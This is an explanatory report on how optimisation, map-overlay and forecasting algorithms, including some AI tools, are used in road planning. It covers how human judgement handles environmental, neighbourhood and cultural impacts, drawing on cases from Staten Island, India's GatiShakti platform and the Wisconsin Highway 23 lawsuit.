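# AI in transportation planning and human judgement about environmental, neighbourhood and cultural impacts

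## How planners use algorithms, and where human judgement enters

Transportation planning is how public agencies decide which roads, railways and bus services to build, change or run. Planners have used computers for this since the mid-twentieth century, first to forecast traffic and later to compare routes, write timetables and rank projects. Agencies and their contractors have recently begun to try language models, which are AI systems that read and write prose, on environmental studies and letters from the public. A "planning algorithm" is any computer procedure that forecasts, ranks or generates options for a transport decision, and many are not AI in the current sense.

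Transport decisions affect things that a computer may have little information about, such as a wetland, a street with only one safe crossing, or a burial ground whose location a tribe keeps private. Human review means that a named person examines an algorithm's output and has the authority to change or reject it before it takes effect. How well this review protects such places depends on what the algorithm counted and what the reviewer can see.

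### Three kinds of algorithm

An optimisation algorithm searches through many possible plans for the best one by a stated measure. That measure is the objective function, the quantity that the program must make as small or as large as possible. A constraint is a condition that any acceptable answer must satisfy. For an imagined widening of a two-lane highway between two towns, planners might write:

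- Objective function: make the construction cost as small as possible.
- Constraint: demolish no more than ten houses.

Suppose that widening a road on the north side costs $40 million and removes 30 houses, while widening it on the south side costs $44 million and removes none. If the program only minimises cost, it selects the north side. If it must also remove no more than ten houses, it selects the south side. Planners could instead add a price for each demolished house to the total cost, and the program would select the south side once that price exceeded about $133,000 ($4 million divided by 30). The program's arithmetic is correct in each case, but people chose to minimise cost, set the limit of ten houses and set the price of a house.

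Statistical prediction uses patterns in past data to estimate an unknown, such as how many cars will use a road in 2050. Some predictive models are short equations that an engineer can read. Machine-learning programs fit more complicated relationships to the data, which are often harder to interpret. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Role and Use Within State DOTs* (Egge, Tate and colleagues, 2026), a study for Louisiana's department of transportation (DOT), describes a comparison of the two approaches for predicting pavement wear in Iowa. The machine-learning model was more accurate than the state's older equations, but engineers could interpret the equations, and unrecorded repairs could make the newer model's predictions less accurate.

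A language model learns from large amounts of text and writes by predicting what comes next. It can summarise a technical report or draft a chapter of one, but a fluent draft may contain false statements. A coding agent is a language model that can also open files, search and run programs.

Official definitions of AI do not match these distinctions. Egge and colleagues note that Georgia's state policy defines AI broadly enough to include both simple machine-learning models and language models. Their own four-level scale begins with fixed rules, such as pre-timed traffic signals. A count of "AI uses" in government can therefore include much ordinary software.

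### What US law requires

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they decide on it. A categorical exclusion, the lightest of NEPA's three levels of study, covers types of project that normally have no significant effect, such as routine resurfacing. Agencies write an environmental assessment when they do not yet know whether the effects will be significant. The assessment leads either to a finding of no significant impact or to an environmental impact statement (EIS), the fullest study, which compares alternatives. The current rule for highway, rail and transit projects applies to documents prepared after 3 July 2025 (*Environmental Impact and Related Procedures*, Electronic Code of Federal Regulations [eCFR], 2025). The U.S. Department of Transportation updated its department-wide procedures at the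 same time, for the first time since 1985, because the White House's Council on Environmental Quality had rescinded its own NEPA procedures (*Procedures for Considering Environmental Impacts*, U.S. Department of Transportation, 2025).

Section 106 of the National Historic Preservation Act sets out a separate review process for historic places. *Historic Properties and Federal Responsibilities* (DeSantis, 2023), a guide for Congress, describes four steps. The agency first determines whether the project is of a type that could affect historic properties. It then draws an "area of potential effects", which can extend well beyond the construction site, and looks for historic properties inside it. Next it judges whether the project would damage the qualities that make those properties historic. If so, it negotiates ways to avoid, reduce or compensate for the harm. From the second step on, the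 agency must consult the state's historic preservation officer and any tribe that attaches religious or cultural significance to the places at risk. The review covers places that are on the National Register of Historic Places or qualify for it. If the agency finds no historic property and nobody it consulted objects within 30 days, the review ends.

Publicly owned parks have the strongest protection, under Section 4(f) of the Department of Transportation Act of 1966. The section also covers publicly owned recreation areas and wildlife refuges, and both public and private historic sites. The federal government may approve a transport project that uses such land only if no feasible and prudent alternative exists and the project includes all possible planning to minimise harm. An exception allows uses with a trivial ("de minimis") impact, and federal regulations require states to have procedures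 for public notice and comment on findings that an impact is de minimis.

NEPA and Section 106 require agencies to consider impacts and consult, but not to reach a particular outcome. The Eno Center for Transportation's *New NEPA Regulations Narrow Federal Review Requirements* describes NEPA as purely procedural in light of the Supreme Court's 2025 Eagle County ruling. Section 106 obliges an agency to "take into account" the effects on historic properties, but DeSantis points out that the agency need not choose the option that best avoids harm. An agency can lawfully demolish an old mill after studying the loss and consulting everyone with an interest in it. Section 4(f) limits the decision itself, so it is closer to a constraint in an optimisation model, although officials still have to judge which alternatives are "prudent".

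### One highway from plan to approval

Many people would work on the imagined widening before construction. The Federal Highway Administration's planning guide *Human Environment and Communities* covers 43 key decisions in long-range planning, funding, corridor planning and environmental review, and includes a question or task about the affected community for 29 of them.

The road first appears in a regional plan. Planners run a travel demand model, which predicts how many trips people will make, where, by what means and on which roads. They must judge how many homes and jobs to assume for each district, and which measures to use when comparing possible futures. The FHWA guide advises them to include measures of community impact at this stage. NEPA does not apply to the plan, because preparing it needs no federal approval. But the eCFR rule allows agencies to carry information and results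 from planning into the later environmental documents, so a doubtful assumption in the regional forecast can reappear years later in the case for the road.

Next the state decides which projects to fund and in what order. To help with this, Indiana's DOT uses a program that groups nearby and similar road jobs into larger contracts. Egge and colleagues report that it cut the work from weeks to hours. Officials still have to weigh local support and opposition, which can move a project up or down the list.

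Engineers then look for an alignment. They may lay maps of slopes, houses and wetlands over one another, or use an optimisation algorithm to search for the cheapest route. Someone has to choose the maps, decide how much each should count, and set where the project begins and ends. Under the federal rule in the eCFR, a project must connect logical end points, be worth building even if no other improvement follows, and leave open the alternatives for other foreseeable projects. An optimiser given only a three-mile segment cannot determine whether that segment is too short.

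Environmental review begins with a judgement about how significant a project's effects are likely to be, which determines the level of study. Specialists then write the documents, and a language model may draft parts of them. A state highway department can prepare the documents itself, but the federal agency must give guidance, take part and evaluate the result independently. US law also allows a state to formally take over the federal agency's responsibilities, including this evaluation. The people who prepare a document and the people who evaluate it may then belong to the same state government.

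Archaeologists may use a predictive model to decide where to dig test pits. The model estimates the probability that a site lies in a certain place. The agency and the officers and tribes it consults judge whether the site qualifies as historic and whether the road would harm it.

The public can comment during the same period. A state must hold or offer a hearing if the project needs a lot of land, substantially harms neighbouring property or has other significant effects. The state then sends the FHWA the transcript and copies of all written statements. Software can group thousands of comments by topic, which helps staff find common complaints. It is less clearly useful for a single letter reporting a spring or family cemetery that is not on any map, and a person has to recognise why that letter matters.

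At the end, an official decides whether the benefits justify the remaining harm. If the official approves the project, the state must keep the promises in the environmental documents. For example, it must build a promised noise wall unless the FHWA agrees in writing to change or drop it.

### How an impact drops out of the calculation

Effects on nature, neighbourhoods or historic places can fail to influence an algorithm's answer for three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

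First, an impact may be missing from the data because nobody measured it. For example, places covered by Section 106 that qualify for the National Register but are not on it often have thinner records than listed ones. DeSantis explains that tribes may also be reluctant to reveal where sacred sites are. A route search that uses only the Register's maps treats all of this land as if it had no historic or sacred sites. A reviewer looking at the same maps will not see the error, so finding these places requires fieldwork and consultation.

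An agency may also measure an effect and give it no weight. In the widening example, the planners knew that building on the north side would mean losing 30 houses. If the objective function contains only construction cost and no constraint covers houses, that loss doesn't affect the answer, even if a table lists it alongside. A reviewer can catch this omission fairly easily by asking what the program minimised, but correcting it is harder because somebody must decide how much a house, or a stand of old trees, should count against a million dollars.

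An average can hide an effect even after planners have measured and weighted it. Suppose the wider road saves 10,000 drivers two minutes a day but adds 20 minutes a day to the walks of 200 residents who can no longer cross it. The total saving is 20,000 minutes and the total loss is 4,000, so the average person gains about a minute and a half. That average is correct, but it hides the serious loss to the 200 residents. Similarly, a single accuracy score for a whole city can hide forecasting errors that affect some groups more than others. Egge and colleagues warn that biased machine-learning models of travel demand can perform worse for lower-income, minority and less-educated communities. They cite University of Florida research that tested a method for reducing the gap in Chicago and Austin while keeping the predictions accurate. To find these losses and errors, a reviewer needs results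 broken down by group and by place.

### How far state transport departments use AI

State departments already use a lot of AI, though little of it in the decisions described above. Egge and colleagues catalogued more than 60 uses between March and December 2025. Their published index lists 40, including some in cities and other public bodies. Only four come under planning, programming and procurement: the Florida research on travel demand, Indiana's contract grouping, a Montana tool that estimates how long a contract will take, and a federal method for detecting collusion among bidders. None of the four assesses a road's effects on nature or heritage. Most of the others are for tasks such as finding guardrails in photographs, spotting crashes on camera and timing traffic signals.

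The researchers found no state DOT that used AI for travel demand modelling in 2025, and none that had AI agents in routine service. Cohen (2024), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Transportation*, had listed demand forecasting among sixteen categories of potential use. The catalogue is a collection of examples, so it cannot be used to estimate what share of departments use AI. It has few planning entries, perhaps partly because the project's panel had asked for an emphasis on traffic operations, maintenance and engineering. The consulting firm that compiled the catalogue had also built several of the tools it describes.

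Missouri's DOT rejected the output of one of those tools, a model meant to inventory its road medians. Consultants marked medians by hand in 1,000 aerial images to train the model, then ran it on 10,000 images from across the state. It outlined 48 million square metres of median, but many of those areas were not medians and it missed some real ones, so the inventory was not accurate enough to use. Anyone could check this output by looking at the photographs, which is rarely possible with a traffic forecast for 2050.

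Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Transportation*, surveyed people's experience and opinions of AI for Wisconsin's DOT. They received 155 responses from 17 states, but only 34 responses were complete. University and research staff were the largest group. Of those who answered the question, 86.8% had worked with AI, but this reflects who replied more than transport departments in general. The survey covered six areas of use, including road safety, self-driving vehicles and generative AI, but had no separate area for planning or environmental review. The researchers conclude that public agencies are still relatively early in adopting AI.

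Chen and colleagues also interviewed staff from four state DOTs and two engineering firms, and a recurring view was that final judgements should stay with qualified people who understand the wider situation. Nearly all statewide AI policies require some human involvement. Training has not kept up with that expectation. In the survey, 48.3% of respondents reported no formal AI training, and 17.2% had received training in AI tools and platforms.

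## Choosing a highway route from maps of social and natural values

In *Design with Nature* (1969), Ian McHarg, a landscape architect at the University of Pennsylvania, described a method for weighing woods and neighbourhoods against the cost of a road, before planners had computers that could carry it out. Highway departments at the time compared a road's cost with what it would save drivers in time, running costs and accidents. McHarg objected that this left out most of what a road could destroy. He proposed grading the land on many separate maps, combining them, and looking for the corridor where a road would do the least damage.

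### The Richmond Parkway

The Richmond Parkway was a planned road across Staten Island, in New York City. Engineers thought the most cost-efficient route ran through five miles of scenic parkland in the Greenbelt, according to Corbett's *Ian McHarg, Overlay Maps and the Evaluation of Social and Environmental Costs* (2001). Residents protested, and McHarg's firm, Wallace, McHarg, Roberts and Todd, reviewed the possible routes in *The least social cost corridor for Richmond Parkway* (1968).

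*A Step Forward* (2009), a blog summary of McHarg's chapter, lists the sixteen factors he used. Six affected construction costs: slope, surface drainage, soil drainage, bedrock, soil foundation and erosion. One was the danger of tidal flooding. The other nine were values that a road might damage: historic, water, forest, wildlife, scenic, recreation, residential, institutional and land values.

Each factor had three grades. The firm photographed each map as a transparent print, with the highest grade in the darkest tone. It stacked the construction maps first, which together showed the physical obstacles, and then laid the other maps on top one at a time. The darker an area was in the finished stack, the more obstacles and social value it had. McHarg looked for a light corridor between the two ends of the road and concluded that the road should run west of the Greenbelt.

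Nobody built that route or any of the alternatives. Corbett reports that the parkway, since renamed the Korean War Veterans Parkway, remains unfinished. McHarg's maps supported the case for sparing the woods, but *From the Richmond Parkway to the Staten Island Greenbelt* (Nugent, 2016) credits a residents' group, the Staten Island Citizens Planning Committee, with stopping the plans. The committee wanted dense, affordable housing set among long strips of protected land.

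Laying equally dark prints over one another also gives every factor the same importance, a judgement that was easy to overlook. A wood where people walk and animals live could darken the forest, wildlife, scenic and recreation maps, so the same trees could count four times. The Greenbelt may have deserved that much protection, but people could use the method without justifying it.

### The same method on a computer

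Keith Turner, an engineer who began this work in 1966, replaced the transparent prints with tables of numbers. Turner (1978), in *A Decade of Experience in Computer Aided Route Selection*, describes the resulting programs. They are optimisation algorithms and involve no machine learning. The calculation has four steps:

1. Divide the study area into a grid of cells.
2. For each layer, such as soil or scenery, give every cell a cost. This can be in dollars or a score, which in Turner's later system ran from 0 to 9.
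3. Multiply each layer by a weight that represents its importance, then add the layers to get one total for each cell.
4. Search for the chain of cells between the start and the destination with the lowest combined total.

Turner compares the totals to a landscape in which cells with high totals are hills and a good route follows the valleys. A typical search works outwards from the start and records the lowest sum of totals along any route to each cell. When it reaches the destination, it traces the route with the lowest sum back to the start. To find a different second route, Turner's program raised the totals along the middle part of the first route and searched again.

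Suppose a bypass has two possible corridors, each ten cells long. One crosses a marsh and the other cuts through a neighbourhood. The table gives the sum of the ten cells' scores for each layer, with higher numbers meaning more cost or harm.

| Layer | Marsh corridor | Neighbourhood corridor |
|---|---:|---:|
| Construction | 30 | 40 |
| Wetland | 50 | 10 |
| Neighbourhood | 10 | 60 |
| Total with every weight set to 1 | 90 | 110 |
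| Total with the wetland weight raised to 2 | 140 | 120 |

With equal weights, the program selects the marsh corridor. If planners double only the wetland weight, it selects the neighbourhood corridor. The two corridors tie at 115 when the wetland weight is 1.5. The route therefore depends on a number that people choose, as with the price of a house in the highway-widening example.

In an early trial around Lafayette, Indiana, Turner tested more than twenty combinations of factors and weights on seven map layers. Here too, the best corridor moved as the weights changed.

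The largest test of the method in his account was the Southern Tier Expressway, about 100 miles of new four-lane highway in western New York and Pennsylvania. In 1975 and 1976 the project team entered 22 base maps into the computer, including maps of ecologically sensitive areas, population density, and historical, archaeological and cultural sites. They combined these into maps of engineering feasibility, environmental impact, and social and economic benefit. The grid had almost 180,000 cells of 7.8 acres each, so a spring or a family cemetery would fill only a small part of one.

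Besides using the program, planners carried out a separate conventional study, which included routes the public had suggested in opinion surveys. The two methods produced broadly the same major alternatives. Planners discarded some routes from each after inspecting them, and added several that emerged only from the comparison. Comparing the computer's map with their own list of routes gave them a stronger check than looking over the map alone would have.

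Turner reports that the draft environmental impact statement took just over a year instead of the usual two, and that a contentious project ended in substantial agreement. He had designed the system, and he compared the project with normal timescales, not with a similar road planned without the system. The result suggests that a computer can speed up the comparison of routes, but it does not measure how much harm the chosen route avoided.

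### Hopkins's objection

Lewis Hopkins's *Methods for Generating Land Suitability Maps* (1977, reprinted 2014) criticised adding such scores together. Adding them assumes that the scores share a common unit and that the factors are independent of one another, but on most maps neither assumption is true. Hopkins, a planning scholar, returned to the subject in a 2018 exchange with his former student Nikhil Kaza, who published it as *Some Issues with Land Suitability Analysis*.

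Planners run into trouble with units when they turn ranks into numbers. Suppose they grade wetlands as low, medium or high value and score these as 1, 2 and 3. A route through one high-value and one low-value cell then scores 4, the same as a route through two medium-value cells. But the grades only rank the wetlands, so the planners could equally well have used 1, 2 and 5. The first route would then score 6 and the second would still score 4, so the program would select the lower-scoring second route even though the planners still graded every wetland the same. Adding wetland scores to scores for houses or soil makes the problem worse, because a 5 on one map need not represent the same loss as a 5 on another.

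Factors are not independent when the effect of one depends on another. A steep slope may be harmless on firm ground but a serious hazard on loose soil. A small wood may matter little by itself but a great deal if it is the only link between two larger forests. A simple sum gives each factor the same effect everywhere, so it cannot represent either case.

One common response is to choose the weights more carefully. Turner's team used known costs or scientific relationships where it could, and public opinion surveys where those showed a clear preference. For matters such as scenery, it asked specialists from several disciplines. In the analytic hierarchy process, people compare factors two at a time, and their answers are used to calculate the weights. Kaza suggested that this could at least reveal contradictions, as when someone ranks forests above houses, houses above farmland and farmland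 above forests. Hopkins replied that it "mostly adds obfuscation". His complaint seems fair about the arithmetic, since even a carefully chosen weight multiplies a score that may have no real unit. But asking people does at least let those who will live with the road make the value judgement.

Planners can also run the program with several sets of weights, as Turner did when the difference might matter. In the bypass example, this would show that the marsh corridor comes out best only if the wetland weight is below 1.5. Reviewers can then argue about that threshold, which is more useful than arguing about a finished map. But this sensitivity test varies only the weights, so if the scores are meaningless or the factors interact, every run contains the same mistake.

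Hopkins's own remedy was rules of combination, which state in words how factors act together. For the imagined bypass, one rule might exclude steep land wherever the soil is also loose. Another might protect any wood that links two forests. Residents and engineers can read such a rule and say why they disagree with it, which is harder with a weight of 1.5. Hopkins noted that computers in the early 1970s could not apply complex rules to detailed maps but that modern ones can. Even so, he said he knew of only a handful of applications that had explicitly followed his advice. If the rules exclude every possible route, someone must also decide which rule to break, which again means weighing one loss against another.

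Many systems combine scores with simple exclusions. Eastman's textbook chapter on map-based evaluation describes a weighted sum that planners can multiply by constraints to exclude forbidden land regardless of its other scores. Without such a constraint, a burial ground is only one layer in the sum, and large enough advantages in the other layers can outweigh it.

Kaza also asked whether machine learning could avoid the problem. Decision makers would point to good sites, and a program would work out the implicit rules from their examples. Hopkins doubted it, because few expert judgements have been recorded for a program to learn from, and because planners who find suitable land must still decide what to do with it.

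People may also disagree about the goal itself. Turner wrote that the computer could assure an unbiased search "based on a given set of criteria", but the dispute on Staten Island was over the criteria. *Planning on the Verge of AI* (2023) describes a similar argument from critics of earlier computer systems for planning, who said that goals are not always agreed in advance and that claims of neutrality were a way to avoid political questions.

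### From a corridor to an exact alignment

A chain of grid cells is a rough corridor. Alignment-optimisation software works out the road's position, curves and height above or below the ground within that corridor. It varies these and estimates costs such as moving earth, within limits on steepness and curvature. Planners can add prices or no-go areas for protected land. The output is precise enough to look like an engineering design, but it depends on the same kinds of choices as McHarg's maps.

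Some of this software now includes machine learning. Planetizen's *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* states that planners use neural networks, a form of machine learning, to design street alignments from land use, topography and other data. It names no agency or product, so it is weak evidence of how common this is. The Louisiana study's catalogue of state AI projects includes no planning tool that chooses a route. No route optimiser tests whether the road is needed, a judgement that usually depends on a traffic forecast.

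### India's PM GatiShakti platform

India uses map layers to plan roads on a far larger scale. Its government launched the PM GatiShakti National Master Plan in October 2021 to stop ministries from planning roads, railways, ports and pipelines in isolation. *PM Gati Shakti National Mission Plan (NMP)* (Kandimalla and Saxena, 2025), a case study from a division of India's electronics ministry, describes the plan's digital platform, which is mainly a geographic information system (software that stores, displays and compares maps). BISAG-N, the government institute that built the platform, also uses machine learning for tasks such as modelling terrain. The study lists future plans for the platform that include using AI to predict needs and allocate resources.

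The layers include existing and planned transport, power lines, telecom towers, terrain, land use and forests. Kandimalla and Saxena variously give the number of layers as more than 200, more than 1,400 and more than 1,600. NBM&CW's *PM GatiShakti National Master Plan Evaluates 293 Infra Projects*, a trade report, puts it at about 1,700. Accuracy matters more than the total, and the case study acknowledges that incomplete or outdated layers, such as inconsistent data on forest land, lead to poor planning.

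India's Ministry of Road Transport and Highways (2025) told parliament that it plans all national highway projects in line with GatiShakti principles. The ministry said the platform and a related tool for writing project reports help planners take account of forests and ecologically sensitive areas, which would reduce both ecological harm and the need for clearances. A road that avoids land recorded as forest may need fewer clearances but still cause ecological harm, because elephants also cross farmland that no forest layer includes.

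Kandimalla and Saxena say the platform finds routes that minimise cost and environmental impact, but they publish no formula or weights for doing so. A reader therefore cannot tell how much extra cost would justify a detour around a forest.

#### Who reviews a proposed road

India's Network Planning Group examines projects that cost more than 5 billion rupees (500 crore). According to the Press Information Bureau's official booklet *Transforming India's Infrastructure*, its members are the heads of planning in the infrastructure ministries. A support unit of subject specialists assists the programme, and a committee of senior officials under the Cabinet Secretary approves changes to the master plan. The Ministry of Commerce & Industry told parliament that the group had evaluated 352 projects worth 16.1 trillion rupees. It said the group looks for integrated planning, links between modes of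 transport, connections to the final destination and development around the site.

This is human review by people with authority, but most of those tests concern how well a project fits the transport network. Environmental approval is a separate process. For a large highway, an expert appraisal committee of the environment ministry examines the likely damage and can attach conditions, but the road authority has usually chosen an alignment by then. Kandimalla and Saxena confirm that land acquisition and environmental approvals are outside the platform's scope, and that some highways stall waiting for forest clearance even after planners have aligned them on the portal.

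#### Claims about time saved

The best-known figure for the platform's speed comes from internal government estimates, which Nandi cites in the news report *Centre considers releasing GatiShaakti master plan in public domain*. They forecast that approvals would take around 162 days instead of 600 in some cases, but this is not a measured average. A highways official also told Nandi that the platform had sped up early route planning for five new corridors.

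The case study provides little evidence for checking these claims. It reports that India has no standard measures of outcomes such as shorter journeys, and that monitoring focuses on whether projects are complete. It also says GatiShakti contributed to India's rise from 44th to 38th in a World Bank logistics ranking between 2018 and 2023, but the platform did not exist for more than half of that period.

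Times Of Ahmedabad's *Ministerial group proposes quicker green nods for PM Gati Shakti projects* (2023) describes a proposal to speed up environmental clearance for GatiShakti projects above the 500-crore threshold. Experts warned that this could weaken the assessment of projects in ecologically vulnerable regions. Using a map to find conflicts quickly saves time without harming the forest, but shortening a field survey may leave no record of what lives there.

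#### Forests and displaced people

Independent studies of the platform's effect on forests are hard to find, so most outside evidence comes from reports on individual roads, which do not mention GatiShakti. The reports on national highways are still relevant because the highways ministry says it applies GatiShakti principles to all such projects, but they cannot show that the software led to the choice of a particular route.

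Hindustan Times' *Bengal e-way to impact protected forest land* reports on a 235-kilometre section of a planned expressway between Varanasi and Kolkata. The environment ministry's committee cleared the section although it would use more than 103 hectares of reserved and protected forest, partly in a tiger landscape. The road also needs 1,522 hectares of private farmland and barren land. The highways authority proposed 20 underpasses for elephants and other wildlife, and the committee required each to span at least 300 metres, as the local forest officer had recommended. The officer's knowledge therefore shaped the crossings, but the road would still go through the forest. A conservationist told the newspaper that taking forest near elephant corridors would worsen the region's deadly conflicts between people and elephants.

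A shorter project in Uttarakhand, in northern India, met stronger resistance in July 2026. ETV Bharat's *Bhaniawala-Rishikesh Road Widening Through Forested Area Threatens Thousands Of Trees* (2026) reports that the highways authority planned to widen 20 kilometres of road through an elephant corridor, putting about 3,000 trees at risk. The authority said it had narrowed the road's strip of land in the forest from 60 to 23 metres and included elephant underpasses. Residents objected after felling had begun with permits. Climate Fact Checks' *Ken-Betwa and Rishikesh Protests Expose Rising Environmental Risks in India’s Infrastructure Drive* reports that environmental groups welcomed the later suspension of the work and demanded a review of the route and an independent ecological assessment.

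Rathore (2026), in *Why tree cutting on Dehradun highway could upend the life*, writes that beyond the loss of trees, the road posed a more direct threat to the Van Gujjars, a community who live in the forest. A map layer that marks land as forest may show a planner nothing about the people who depend on it.

Farmers in Maharashtra have fought the Shaktipeeth Expressway, a state project with no reported link to GatiShakti, for similar reasons. According to The Indian Express' *‘What’ll we feed children?’*, the state cancelled its first land notice for Kolhapur district in 2024 after protests and approved a revised route in April 2026. The new route is 54 kilometres longer, and the project needs about 8,760 hectares of land. One farmer on the new route owns barely half an acre, and his family and animals depend on it entirely. On a cost map, his field would be among the cheapest to buy. The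 revised route has also brought new opposition, since rerouting a road can shift the loss to other people.

The committees that review such roads depend on the environmental studies they receive. *The need for rigorous peer-review of Environmental Impact Assessments*, a journal article about a railway in India's Western Ghats, warns that these studies often contain incomplete wildlife data and even manipulated data. It also criticises the lack of independent review and public participation. Checking a flawed study against the platform's layers would help only if the layers came from a separate survey of the land.

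Local people could correct some of these errors if they could see the maps. George, of the consulting firm KPMG, has argued that opening the platform to everyone would let the public suggest corrections and would make environmental assessments fairer and more accurate. The government was considering a public release at the time of Nandi's report. Kandimalla and Saxena's 2025 study still describes login access for ministries and state governments, with limited access for companies. It lists residents not as users but as indirect beneficiaries, who may give feedback and attend consultations.

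## Traffic forecasts and the Wisconsin Highway 23 lawsuit

The argument for building a road usually depends on a forecast of how many people will drive on it. In Wisconsin, a dispute over a forecast delayed a highway expansion for years. The state's department of transportation (WisDOT) planned to widen 19 miles of State Highway 23, a rural road between Fond du Lac and Sheboygan, from two lanes to four. 1000 Friends of Wisconsin, a nonprofit that works on land-use planning, sued the federal and state transport departments in 2011. It suspected that they had overestimated future traffic and that passing lanes might be enough.

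The legislature chose to widen Highway 23 before the agencies prepared the environmental study and traffic forecasts, according to *1000 Friends of Wisconsin, Inc. v. United States Department of Transportation*, a 2015 decision of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin. In 1998 WisDOT told a state legislator that it had no plans to widen the road soon, and that a state commission would first have to recommend the project. The next year the legislature put the widening into a budget bill without waiting for the commission, which obliged WisDOT to go ahead.

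### The four steps of a travel demand model

A traditional travel demand model divides a region into zones and works through four steps. The example below uses invented numbers for the busiest morning hour on an imaginary two-lane highway between two towns.

1. Trip generation estimates how many trips start and end in each zone. If a zone has 2,500 homes and each produces 0.8 trips in that hour, the total is 2,000 trips.
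2. Trip distribution matches starting points with destinations. Suppose that 1,500 of the 2,000 trips go to the other town. The numbers for every pair of zones form a trip table.
3. Mode choice divides the trips among cars, buses and other means of travel. If 300 people take the bus and the rest drive alone, there are 1,200 cars.
4. Assignment places the cars on particular roads.

The last step has to allow for congestion, because drivers avoid slow roads. Most models use a volume-delay formula, which estimates how long a road takes to drive as it fills up. The standard one, named after the US Bureau of Public Roads, is:

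travel time = empty-road time × [1 + 0.15 × (volume ÷ capacity)⁴]

Suppose the highway takes 20 minutes when empty and has a capacity of 1,000 cars an hour. If all 1,200 cars used it, the trip would take about 26 minutes. A back road takes 23 minutes and, to keep the example simple, never gets congested. Drivers therefore switch to it until the highway also takes 23 minutes, which happens when 1,000 cars are on the highway and 200 are on the back road. Nobody can then save time by changing route. Modellers call this a user equilibrium, and their software searches for it across a whole network of roads, which doesn't require machine learning.

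Because the formula raises volume to the fourth power, small errors in the forecast become large errors in the estimated delay. A 10% increase in traffic raises the delay by 46%, and a 20% increase more than doubles it. An overestimate of new homes in the first step can therefore make a road look far more congested than it will be.

### How the forecast becomes a reason to widen

Suppose widening the imagined highway doubles its capacity to 2,000 cars an hour. All 1,200 drivers now use it, and the trip takes 20.4 minutes instead of 23. Each driver saves 2.6 minutes, which adds up to about 52 hours for the whole group. If planners value an hour at $20 and count 250 such mornings a year, the benefit is about $261,000 a year. They would add the savings at other times of day and in later years, when forecast traffic growth makes the savings larger, and compare the total with the cost of the road.

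This sum counts only the people in the cars. It leaves out a child who can no longer cross the road to school, a shop that loses its customers when an entrance closes, and a family's attachment to a farm. Planners can estimate some of these losses separately, but they are hard to express in dollars. *Different journeys, same struggle* (Yarbrough and Smith-Colin, 2023) reviews research on this difficulty. In one US case it describes, planners gave the output of the regional travel demand model more weight than knowledge gained from experience.

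A landowner beside Highway 23 who had already lost part of his property to the project said the wider road would spoil his enjoyment of the rest. His statement helped establish the group's right to sue, but it did not affect the traffic forecast, which did not include how people felt about the land.

The Highway 23 forecast influenced the decision mainly by determining which designs met a minimum level of service, the grade engineers give a road for how freely traffic moves on it. The agencies rejected the passing-lane designs because, at the forecast traffic volumes, they would fall below an acceptable grade before 2035. When there is a minimum grade, a slightly lower forecast can keep an alternative that a slightly higher one would rule out. An alternative that fails is also dropped before anyone weighs the land it would spare against the travel time it would add.

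### What the forecasters did

WisDOT used two forecasting tools. The first, a program called TAFIS, fits a trend to past traffic counts and extends it into the future. It doesn't account for expected changes in population, development or the number of lanes. The second, a travel demand model for north-eastern Wisconsin, does account for these changes. WisDOT generally considered the model more accurate but used TAFIS as a check in case the model was poorly calibrated.

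If the model's figure was more than 10% above the TAFIS figure, WisDOT's policy was to choose a compromise. In the court's example, TAFIS predicts 7,800 cars a day, the model predicts 9,500, and the compromise is 8,580, 10% above the TAFIS figure. Staff were also supposed to keep the growth rate between 0.5% and 5%, with some exceptions, and to use "sound and logical judgment" about whether it made sense.

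The opponents pointed out that traffic on the highway had been falling since it peaked in about 2005. They expected the decline to continue because the baby-boom generation was ageing, a smaller share of Americans was in the labour force and younger people were choosing to drive less. The forecast still showed growth. It projected a 43% rise on one segment, from 12,181 vehicles a day in 2012 to 17,400 in 2035, according to *How Wisconsin Highway Opponents Cried ‘Peak Car’ (and Won)*, an article on the group's website.

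New population figures strengthened their case. Shortly before the agencies issued the final environmental impact statement (EIS) in March 2014, another state department projected that the population around Highway 23 would grow only about a third as fast as previously expected. The agencies included the new figures in the EIS and acknowledged that development might be slower, but they did not revisit the traffic forecast.

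### The court's decisions

In May 2015 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin cancelled the federal approval of the project. NEPA requires an agency to identify its methods clearly enough for outsiders to understand and challenge them. WisDOT had described its two tools in general terms but had not published what each predicted for Highway 23. The court concluded that a reader "has no idea how WisDOT applied TAFIS and TDM" (the travel demand model) to reach its figures. WisDOT's procedure called for human judgement, but nobody outside the department could tell whether staff had adjusted the results, or why. The court also ordered the agencies to consider whether the new population figures would change the forecast.

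The group lost its other arguments. The court found that the agencies had studied three passing-lane designs in enough detail. It also let WisDOT keep its travel demand model. The group said the model had a high margin of error on rural roads, but it had not pointed to a more accurate method.

WisDOT then wrote a memorandum explaining the forecast. The judge's second decision, *1000 Friends of Wisconsin Inc v. United States Department of Transportation* (Adelman, 2016), found that the memorandum showed WisDOT had not followed its own 10% rule. On four of the seven segments, the model's figures were 14.5%, 13.7%, 11.8% and 18.2% higher than those from TAFIS, and WisDOT had used the model's figure each time instead of a compromise. Under the standard volume-delay formula, 18.2% more traffic nearly doubles the delay, although WisDOT may have used other formulas to grade the road.

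WisDOT replied that both figures were within 10% of their average. This test is much looser, because it allows the model's figure to be as much as 22% above the TAFIS figure. Adelman called it an apparent "after-the-fact rationalization". But WisDOT also departed from its policy in ways that did not raise the forecast, such as accepting growth rates below its usual minimum of 0.5% on some segments.

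WisDOT also argued that lower population growth would not affect the forecast, because the model used the type and location of new development, not general population figures. Adelman answered that the model did use projections of the number of households, and that a forecaster needs to know how many homes to expect as well as where they will be. In the trip-generation step, fewer homes produce fewer trips. The agencies' lawyers later argued that the two sets of population projections differed by only 5,218 people, or 6.7% of the area's projected population in 2040. Adelman rejected this justification because WisDOT had not given it in the memorandum. He refused to restore the approval.

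Neither decision found that the forecast was wrong. Adelman explained in 2016 that he had concluded in his earlier ruling only that he could not tell whether it was wrong. He also found nothing in the EIS showing how a lower forecast would have affected the choice between four lanes and passing lanes. A court today might examine a forecast less closely, since the Supreme Court's 2025 Eagle County ruling told judges to defer more to agencies.

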